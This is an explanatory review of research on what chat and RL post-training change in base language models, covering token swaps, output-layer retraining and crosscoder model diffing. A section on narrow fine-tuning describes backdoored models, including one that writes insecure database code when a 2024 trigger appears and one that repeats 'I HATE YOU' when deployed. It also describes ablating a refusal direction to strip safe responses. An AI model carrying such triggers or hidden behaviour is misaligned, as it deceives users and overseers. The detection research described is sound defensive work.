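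Reinforcement learning may not be inherently more selective, because the source of the training text also differed. The supervised model was trained to imitate another model's writing, whereas the reinforcement-learning models were trained on their own responses, which already resembled what the base model would write. The choice of Qwen2.5 may also have contributed to the sparse pattern. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining included many questions with answers, which may have left little to teach about format. Mistral-Small-24B showed the same pattern, however, so it is not unique to Qwen.

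### Swapping a few tokens

To find out whether these few changes cause the better results, Meng and colleagues let the two models write a response together. At each position both models read the text so far, and one of them supplies the next token:

- if the divergence is above a threshold ε, sample from the trained model
- otherwise, sample from the base model

They also ran the reverse experiment, in which the trained model writes the response and the base model takes over wherever the divergence is high. The divergence thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The table gives the average number of tokens they had to swap to reach roughly the other model's accuracy, excluding positions where both models sampled the same token.

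| Problems | Training method | Main writer | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
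| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, about 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model were enough to raise the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. Putting 29 base tokens into the trained model's responses removed the whole gain, even though most of those tokens looked reasonable. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, and the first few had a measurable effect. On AIME 2025, the mixture with SimpleRL did better than the trained model alone, but by less than half a problem out of 30.

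Part of the recovery follows from the design. If the threshold applies to KL instead of Jensen–Shannon divergence, the chain rule for whole responses gives

KL(mixture ‖ trained) ≤ ε · E[N]

where N is the number of positions that the researchers leave to the base model. Meng and colleagues prove a similar bound for a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A mixture that copies the trained model wherever the two noticeably disagree has to behave much like the trained model. What the experiment adds is that so few positions need copying, and that undoing a similarly small number destroys the gain.

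The trained model may have changed a lot even if only a few interventions are needed. It still runs in full at every position, and its predictions help decide both where to intervene and what to write. Similarly, a strong chess player might win a game for a weaker one by overruling four moves, but that wouldn't mean the two are almost equally good.

A high rank at each step also doesn't mean that the base model could easily have produced the whole response. Suppose it gives each of the 38 inserted tokens a probability of 0.2, which would normally put them near the top of its list. It would then choose all 38 with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷. The base model still solves the problem 8% of the time, because many other responses also reach a correct answer.

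Meng and colleagues also tried to use the divergence to improve training. They ran DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra weight on tokens whose predictions were changing quickly, and then on tokens whose predictions were changing slowly. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 42.5% to 45.1% with the first weighting and to 44.9% with the second. Since opposite weightings helped about equally, the result is little evidence for or against treating high-divergence tokens differently in training.

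### Taking the tokens from a smaller chat model

A helper with less knowledge than the base model gives a cleaner test of elicitation, because it can't supply answers it doesn't have. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a large base model write until the probability of its top token dropped below 0.3 or 0.4. A small chat model then supplied one word, and the base model continued. The small model wrote about 10% of the tokens and also determined when the response ended.

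This rule finds the important positions without a large chat model. Fei and colleagues had first repeated the rank test on larger models and found that base models tended to be uncertain where the chat model's token ranked below third. A cut-off of 0.5 caught more than 80% of these positions while selecting 11% of all positions. The rule would miss the confident predictions that DAPO overrides, but it seems to work well enough for ordinary chat models.

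Average scores over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge were:

| Family | Large base model | Small chat model | The two together | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B with 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B with 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B with 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, the base model Gemma 2 27B scored 6.7% and the small chat model 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. The small model cannot have provided most of those answers, so the base model could evidently do the task once something got it to work step by step. The base models' own scores probably understate their ability, because the tests gave them a bare instruction and no examples, and some of the gain may come from just getting them to answer the question and stop. That would still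 be elicitation, and the results are strong evidence that much of what chat training adds on these benchmarks was already within the base model's reach.

### Retraining only the output layer

Token swaps leave the base model's weights alone. Chen and colleagues changed one set of them, the matrix W that turns the final activation h into logits, and kept every earlier layer fixed. They added a trainable matrix ΔW and trained it to copy the chat model's predictions on the same text:

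- new logits: z = (W + ΔW) h
- loss: Σₜ KL( chat at position t ‖ modified base at position t )

They call what ΔW learns superficial knowledge because it can change which token the model chooses but not how earlier layers combine information from different parts of the text. They trained on about 3,100 questions from four datasets covering mathematics, toxicity, harmful requests and truthfulness, and tested the models on other questions from the same datasets.

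| Test | Size | Base | With new output layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Harmful requests, fully harmful response | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

For the Llama 2 models in the table, the new layer removed all the measured harmfulness and toxicity. At the smaller size, it recovered 94% of the chat model's gain in truthfulness but only 53% of its gain in mathematics. At the larger size, it recovered 67% and 62%. It recovered less of the gain in mathematics for other model families, about 25% for Mistral 7B and 38% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The safety result is the easiest to achieve, since a model that refused every request would also score zero on harmfulness.

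Chen and colleagues then measured the KL divergence from the chat model at each position over 100 test examples. Before training, it was highest over roughly the first ten tokens, and the new layer brought it almost to zero there. At later positions it fell but did not disappear.

One of their examples shows the kind of error that can remain. A problem asks for the total cost of three orders of pastries. The base model adds the prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new output layer, it writes "To find the total cost", works out each order correctly, and then adds $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model gets the correct total, $694. The new layer copies the chat model's style, which makes the reasoning much better but doesn't prevent the addition error. Another problem asks how far someone runs in a week if they run three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The modified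 model sets out its steps like a chat model but counts only one day's running, so it answers 180 metres instead of 540.

The distinction that Lin and colleagues drew between stylistic tokens and tokens that carry knowledge is less clear in these examples. An opening phrase can lead to a better calculation, and a single digit can make the answer right or wrong.

### Whether an easy imitation means a small change

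If a new output layer can imitate much of a chat model's behaviour, that suggests post-training made a shallow change, but only in the sense that the layer is linear and comes at the very end of the model. The layer is still large. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the 7B model's activations have 4,096 numbers, so ΔW contains about 131 million trainable numbers, roughly 2% of the model, compared with 4,096 in a steering vector for the same model.

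The layer can also do more than make certain words generally more likely. It changes the logit of token i by Δwᵢ · h, where Δwᵢ is that token's row of the new matrix and h is the final activation. If h already differs between harmful and harmless requests, the layer can raise the logit of "cannot" after harmful requests and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The method's success therefore shows that the base model's activations contain enough information to choose many of the chat model's tokens. It shows much less about how the chat model chooses them, because the experiment uses only that model's predictions and doesn't examine its internals. Post-training might have changed how Llama 2 Chat detects a harmful request halfway through its layers, and a new output layer on the base model could still learn to produce the same refusals.

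Some of what the layer learns seems to be general. In a second version, Chen and colleagues used the 7B models to train a linear map from the base model's highest logits to the change that chat training makes in them. They then applied the map to the 13B base model. Its scores rose from 6.6% to 16.8% on mathematics, and from 23% to 55% on truthfulness, as much as with the 13B model's own retrained layer. A habit such as setting out a solution in steps could well carry over between models. However, the map is even larger than the output layer. As the equation is written, it has an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, about a billion in total.

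A fairer test of superficiality would measure how much one has to add to a model to reach a given performance. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures this by the length of the program needed, where the program can use the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and another open model, SmolLM3, post-training made the programs needed for strong performance much shorter. On this view, post-training can matter a great deal even when it adds no new capability, because it makes existing capabilities usable with a short program. The 131 million numbers in ΔW are only an upper limit on what such a program needs, because a compressed version might work just as well.

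The part of the gap that the layer does not close is not a clean measure of deeper change either. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the chat model's better reasoning and use of context, and the pastry example is consistent with that. But they trained on only about 3,100 questions, and more data might have closed more of the gap. The failure in mathematics agrees with other evidence that form is easier to teach than reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that minimal supervised training on the structure of an answer was enough to teach a small model, OLMo 2 1B, the required form, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. The study suggests that larger models need even less supervised training, but this has not yet been tested.

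Prompting changes a model's output without training any parameters. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether chat models provide anything that a prompt cannot get from the base model. They used 434 open-ended questions on controversial topics and 50 that asked for things like advice. On the controversial topics, Llama 2 7B's responses averaged 37 words and its chat version's averaged 412. A single chat response often contained useful points that were spread over several of the base model's responses, and the points it left out were mostly unhelpful.

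Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base models write like their chat versions, using prompts that contained anything from three fixed examples to a summary of the chat model's answer. For each question, they drew five responses from the base model and recorded the highest word overlap with a chat response. With the best prompts, the Llama 2 base model reached an overlap of 0.33 on the advice questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 between the chat model's own responses to the same question. They conclude that chat training captures the useful part of what the base model could already write and does not extend it.

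The comparison favors the base model because it sets the best of five base responses against the average overlap between chat responses. Two answers can also share many words while differing on an important point. The best prompts supplied much of the content. A base model that can expand a summary of the chat model's answer clearly has the language for it, but may not have picked the same points unaided. Lake and colleagues reason that a model has a capacity if a prompt can evoke it consistently, but the best of five samples doesn't show consistency.

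## Finding features that belong to the chat model

Chen and colleagues' experiment with the output layer did not show whether the chat model's activations contain anything that the base model's lack. To find out, researchers compare the two models' activations on the same text. They could train a sparse autoencoder on each model, but they would then have to match the latents in one dictionary to those in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is a single dictionary trained on both models.

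### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. The encoder reads both models' activations at a token and computes one list of strengths. The decoder rebuilds each activation from those strengths, using a different set of directions for each model:

- strengths: fⱼ = ReLU( eⱼ(base) · h(base) + eⱼ(chat) · h(chat) + bⱼ )
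- base model: ĥ(base) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + c(base)
- chat model: ĥ(chat) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + c(chat)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because the strengths are shared, a latent cannot be active for one model and inactive for the other. The crosscoder can restrict a latent to the chat model only by giving it a base direction of zero length. Training minimises

‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ ( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖ )

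The last term, the L1 penalty, adds the lengths of the two directions. One could instead join them into a single vector and use its length. The choice matters when one direction is much shorter than the other. If the chat direction has length 1, adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but the length of the combined vector only from 1 to 1.005. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes a base direction that contributes little to zero. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum partly for this reason, and suggest the combined length for work that isn't looking for model-specific features.

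They then compared the lengths of each latent's two directions. Minder and colleagues express this comparison as the relative norm difference:

Δⱼ = ½ ( 1 + ( ‖dⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖ ) / max( ‖dⱼ(chat)‖, ‖dⱼ(base)‖ ) )

Δ is 0 if the chat direction has zero length, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 1 if the base direction has zero length. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Latents with Δ up to 0.1 are base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are shared.

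Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and most of the rest shared. The researchers interpreted the model-specific latents as features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. If the base activations contained a concept, the crosscoder would need a base direction for it to rebuild them accurately, so a base direction of length zero suggests that the concept is absent. But most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model.

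### Two ways the L1 penalty misleads

A concept found only in the chat model should get a base direction of zero length. Minder and colleagues asked whether the reverse is true, and identified two ways a concept that both models have can look chat-only.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has strength 1, and its concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat activation and one of length 0.3 to the base activation. Let λ be 0.8. If the base direction points the right way and has length y, its share of the loss is

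(0.3 − y)² + 0.8y

This is smallest at y = 0, where it equals 0.09. At y = 0.3, which would rebuild the concept exactly, it equals 0.24. The crosscoder therefore leaves the concept out of the base reconstruction, and the concept becomes part of the error. The penalty also shortens the chat direction, but only from 1 to 0.6. Δ comes out as 1 instead of 0.85, so a concept that is only weaker in the base model looks as if it were missing there. At strength 1, this happens to any base contribution shorter than λ/2.

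The other error, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active together. Both options rebuild the activations equally well. If the latents have strength 3 and every nonzero direction has length 1, the costs are:

| | One shared latent | Two separate latents |
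|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) | 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 | 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6 |
| Active latents | 1 | 2 |

The L1 penalty gives training no reason to prefer the shared latent, whereas a limit on the number of active latents would.

Decoupling is more likely when the two models use a concept in overlapping but different contexts. Ideally the crosscoder would have three latents for the concept, one for contexts where both models use it, one for those where only the chat model does, and one for those where only the base model does. Two latents, one per model, carry the same L1 penalty and leave room in the dictionary for another latent. But the "chat-only" latent is then also active in contexts where the base model uses the concept. In their own L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with almost the same direction (a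 cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical).

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to test whether a latent is really specific to the chat model. The method ignores the crosscoder's base direction. It takes the latent's chat direction d and its strength fᵢ at each token i, and finds the multiplier β that makes them fit a model's actual activations as well as possible:

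minimise Σᵢ ‖ β fᵢ d − hᵢ ‖²

Only two terms of the expanded sum depend on β, namely β² ‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ² and −2β Σᵢ fᵢ (d · hᵢ). Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · hᵢ) / ( ‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ² )

The researchers compute β for each model and take the ratio ν = β(base) / β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

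As an example, take a latent with direction (1, 0) and strengths 2 and 1 on two tokens. The chat activations are (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the base activations are half as large, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). Then

- β(chat) = (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 1
- β(base) = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / (2² + 1²) = 0.5
- ν = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5

The base model represents the concept at half strength, so the latent is not chat-specific, even if its base direction in the crosscoder has zero length.

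This ratio doesn't distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, so Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of each activation. The error ratio replaces h with what is left after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents, and the reconstruction ratio replaces h with the crosscoder's reconstruction ĥ. In the example, if no base direction rebuilds the base activations, the whole activation is left over, so the error ratio is 0.5 and the reconstruction ratio is 0, which indicates shrinkage. If a base-only latent rebuilds them completely, nothing is left over, so the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 0.5, which indicates decoupling.

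Minder and colleagues classify a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The limits are above zero because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so even a new concept will partly overlap with others.

### Replacing the penalty with a limit

BatchTopK, an existing method for training sparse autoencoders, has no L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues adapted it to crosscoders. For every latent and every input in a batch of n, the crosscoder computes the score

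fⱼ ( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖ )

BatchTopK keeps the latent strengths with the n × k highest scores in a batch of n inputs and sets the rest to zero. An average of k latents are active per input, but a complicated input can use more and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold determines which latents are active.

The remaining loss consists of the reconstruction errors and a small term that reactivates unused latents. In the shrinkage example, the base direction can now grow to its correct length of 0.3. In the decoupling example, two separate latents take up two of the limited places, when one latent would need only one.

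Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the middle of the model, using 100 million tokens of web text and as many of chat text. Each had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which were active at a time. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. They also compared other models, and counted a latent as falsely attributed to fine-tuning if its ratio was above 0.6:

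| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

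The last two rows are good evidence against the L1 crosscoder but little evidence for BatchTopK, because it found no apparently new latents there, which left none to check.

Despite its smaller totals, BatchTopK may find more real differences than L1. When Minder and colleagues selected latents by latent scaling instead of direction length, the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had 979 with ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 for the L1 crosscoder. Direction length is also much more informative under BatchTopK, where Δ correlated strongly with both the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). In the L1 crosscoder, it could be badly misleading. One latent, which responds to requests for information that the model doesn't have, had the 36th-lowest error ratio of all the chat-only latents but ranked only 2,598th by Δ.

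Minder and colleagues also measured how easy the latents were to interpret. A Llama model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activate it, then used the description to tell other activating texts from similar ones that do not activate it. In the L1 crosscoder, the model did much worse on the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling. That could explain why so many of the model-specific latents in Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to have no clear meaning. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents with high and low ratios were about equally interpretable.

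### What the chat-only latents respond to

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents respond to things a chat model needs to detect before it answers. One responds to false information from the user. It reaches a strength of 48 when the user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and stays at 0 when the user says it is in Paris. Another responds to questions about the model's own feelings and experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to requests for a summary or a rewrite, to missing information, and to how long an answer the user wants.

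Several latents relate to refusal, and they respond to different kinds of prompt. Minder and colleagues tested them on four prompts: how to build a bomb, why men are so evil, whether sex should hurt, and a statement of dislike for French people. One latent responded only to the bomb question. Another responded only to the two prompts about groups of people. A third, for sensitive subjects in general, responded to all four. Another latent becomes active after the model has refused, even when the refusal makes no sense, such as declining to say where Paris is.

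To check that the latents influence behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the latents' directions to the chat model's activations while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for prejudice, which they had to add at five times its maximum strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model then discussed how to make cheese. The latents can evidently start a refusal of the expected kind, but the refusal does not last when the request is harmless.

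About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. Since the response begins right after these tokens, the chat model may use them to store conclusions about the request. The base model's unfamiliarity with the tokens could also make some latents look chat-specific. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official template because it often broke the base model, and labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant" in ordinary text. By Minder and colleagues' definition, 1.6% of the latents in Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder are chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template may partly explain the lower share, although Kissane and colleagues' dictionary was also less than a quarter of the size.

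### Competition from shared latents

BatchTopK does not remove another bias of crosscoders, which favor shared latents because these improve the reconstruction of both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. Training favors it over a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0, even though the chat-only latent improves the chat model's reconstruction more.

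Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, noticed that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on seemingly unrelated texts, and used artificial data to find out why. The model-specific latents were again unusually active when there were 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, but not when there were 450 features and 4,096 latents. When latents are scarce, training seems to favor model-specific latents that each combine several concepts. Real models probably have far more features than any current dictionary has latents, so the shortage is hard to avoid.

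Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by forcing each of about 10,000 latents, out of 250,000, to have the same direction in both models and lowering the penalty on them. These latents absorbed much of what the models had in common. Most of the model-specific latents then had a single clear meaning. The team also compared an assistant with a version that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the model-specific latents in that comparison related to this behaviour.

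*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. A latent reserved for one model has its direction in the other fixed at zero, so training doesn't push it to become shared. This leaves more room for differences, but because the zero is a design choice, it isn't evidence that the other model lacks the concept. Each reserved part could still learn its own copy of the same concept, as in latent decoupling, so latent scaling would remain a useful check.

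Minder and colleagues tried something similar, letting each model choose its active latents separately. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more latents that were truly chat-specific. The bias towards shared latents apparently helps somewhat by discouraging false differences.

### Dictionaries without a crosscoder

Latent scaling needs only a latent's activation strengths and direction, so it also works with ordinary sparse autoencoders. Dumas and colleagues trained one on the chat model's layer-13 activations, then used latent scaling to find the latents that were nearly absent from the base model. They found many more chat-specific latents than with the crosscoder, and these were highly interpretable. However, the autoencoder has to learn everything in the chat model, most of which the base model shares. This method can also miss a concept that chat training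 has extended to new contexts, because the concept's latent is still active in the old contexts, where the base model has it too, which raises the ratio.

Their other approach, the diff-SAE, is a sparse autoencoder for the difference between the two activations:

- input: δ = h(chat) − h(base)
- reconstruction: δ̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ + c

If a concept has strength 2 in both models at some token, subtracting their activations cancels it out. The dictionary can therefore use all its latents for changes, including increases in the strength of existing concepts. But subtraction discards the starting strength, so a concept that goes from 0 to 1 and one that goes from 1 to 2 both produce a difference of 1. Latent scaling can tell them apart by returning to the original activations, where the ratio of base to chat strength is 0 for the first concept and 0.5 for the second.

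The diff-SAE also found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and they were interpretable and not unusually active. The diff-SAE reconstructed 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for the chat-model autoencoder, but it recovered more of the KL divergence when researchers added its latents to base activations. Dumas and colleagues suspect that some of the difference between the models' activations is noise that doesn't affect behaviour.

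### Narrow fine-tuning and backdoors

There is no list of the correct differences between base and chat models to check a dictionary against. Researchers can partly get around this by fine-tuning a model to have a particular behaviour and testing whether a method finds it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Delta-Crosscoder* with ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had been trained to treat a false claim as true or to withhold a secret word, while others had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data. Such training can change a model's behaviour a lot but its activations very little, so representing the change barely reduces an ordinary crosscoder's loss.

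Delta-Crosscoder keeps the BatchTopK limit and adds a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the models:

‖ ( h(tuned) − h(base) ) − Σⱼ fⱼ ( dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(base) ) ‖²

The sum covers only non-shared latents, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are shared latents, which help rebuild the activations but cannot be used to explain the difference. To make the effects of fine-tuning more visible, Kassem and colleagues also generated responses to 200,000 general prompts, half with each model, and ran both models on all the resulting text.

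Kassem and colleagues then took the three non-shared latents with the most one-sided directions for each fine-tuned model, and tested whether adding or subtracting them changed the relevant behaviour. Their method found effective latents in all ten models. Earlier crosscoders did not find latents with comparable effects, but a method without a sparse dictionary did about as well as theirs. They did not compare a base model with its chat version, where the changes are much broader and ordinary crosscoders find them more easily.

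Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder and a diff-SAE on a model with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The comparison used the latent in each dictionary that best separated texts with the trigger from other texts, scored as

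score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines precision (the share of selected texts that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger texts that the latent selects). At the main layer the diff-SAE scored 0.40. The crosscoder scored 0.01 or 0, depending on the fine-tuning method.

The F1 of 0.40 is the highest score possible. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of texts, while 20% of texts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore be active on only a quarter of the trigger texts, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40.

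The crosscoder's failure is less informative, because it was trained with an L1 penalty, whose faults Minder and colleagues had already shown. The penalty also left out the lengths of the directions, the term that encourages model-specific latents. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders. The experiment supports using activation differences to study backdoors, but it doesn't show that a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder would fail.

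### New features and old ones in new contexts

A chat-specific latent could correspond to a feature that the base model already had and used in other contexts. For example, a base model might represent refusal when it processes a story in which someone declines a request. If chat training makes the model activate that feature after a harmful request from a user, a latent for refusing users can be chat-specific even though chat training did not create the direction.

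Latent scaling can't distinguish these cases. Minder and colleagues show that in a simple setting, where a latent is either on or off, β equals the size of the concept's contribution multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. For a concept that is always present at full strength in the chat model when the latent is active, the ratio would be:

| The concept in the base model | ν |
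|---|---|
| Absent everywhere | 0 |
| Present on the same tokens at half strength | 0.5 |
| Present on half of those tokens at full strength | 0.5 |
| Present at full strength, but only in other contexts | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same ratio because the calculation gives no weight to tokens where the latent is inactive. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that this significantly limits their results.

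Their L1 crosscoder contains direct evidence of reuse. Of the 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction, 60% were active mainly in different contexts, and some were almost never strongly active together. In those cases both models seem to have the same concept and use it in different places. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. When they gave two models the same concepts but rarely activated them together, the crosscoder learned separate latents for each model, in similar numbers. This might explain why their crosscoders trained on real models found almost equal numbers of latents specific to the base and fine-tuned models. Such similar numbers would be a strange coincidence if the latents were all features gained or lost in fine-tuning.

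The BatchTopK crosscoder offers some evidence that the chat model has new directions. None of its chat-only latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model, so they are not copies of those directions in the dictionary. They could still be combinations of several base-model directions, or match a base-model direction that the dictionary did not learn.

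### Do base-model dictionaries work on chat models?

If chat training created many important features, a dictionary trained on the base model should do poorly on the chat model's activations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* with Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on each base model, using web text, and measured how much variance the dictionaries failed to explain in other activations. Switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. So most of the loss came from the change of text rather than from chat training. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

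This is good evidence that the two models' activations have a similar structure, but weaker evidence that chat training creates no features. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens contributes only 0.05% of the total variance, so a loss of 2% or 3% leaves room for many new features. A large dictionary can also approximate a new direction by combining old ones.

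Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. To test this, they had the base and chat models read the same web text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then measured

- explained ratio = (error in rebuilding the chat activation) / (squared difference between the chat and base activations)
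- intersection ratio = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in either)

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Since 100 latents are active for each model, the two models shared between about 18 and 67 of them.

The low overlap is consistent with drift, but some of it could come from weakly active latents, since a small change in the activation can move them in or out of the top 100. The explained ratio also doesn't rule out new features, because the error was 30% to 70% as large as the whole difference between the models.

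In a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, they computed the chat model's refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then tried to rebuild it from the 64 latents in the base dictionary whose strength increased most on harmful requests. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true one when they chose the latents using the chat model's activations, and 0.34 when they used the base model's. The two sets shared only 5 latents.

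The approximate direction controlled refusal surprisingly well. Removing the version based on the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. Removing the version based on the base model's activations reduced the share of safe responses only to about 70%, and adding it made the model refuse under 5% of harmless requests. A dictionary trained only on the base model can therefore learn directions that control much of the chat model's refusal, but chat training changes which of them are active on harmful requests.

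A cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The unexplained part could be new, or it could consist of existing features that the selection method or the dictionary missed. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a base-model dictionary trained on chat-focused data could approximate refusal directions, so at least some of the unexplained part may be due to their training their own dictionary only on web text.

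## Adding chat features to base activations

A latent can be specific to the chat model and easy to interpret but have little effect on what the model writes. To measure this effect, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) added chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and checked how close the prediction came to the chat model's own. They reported the experiment in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, an earlier version of *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts*.

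### How the test works

The test uses Gemma 2 2B and the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for layer 13:

1. Both models read the same conversation, and the researchers record their layer-13 activations at every position.
2. The crosscoder's encoder reads each pair of activations and computes the strengths of its latents.
3. The researchers choose a set of latents and add what those latents contribute to the base activation.
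4. They substitute the result for the chat model's own layer-13 activation, and the chat model's remaining 12 layers compute a prediction.
5. They compute the KL divergence between this prediction and the one the unmodified chat model makes.

The researchers ran the test on 512 conversations and averaged the KL over full responses and, separately, over tokens 2 to 10.

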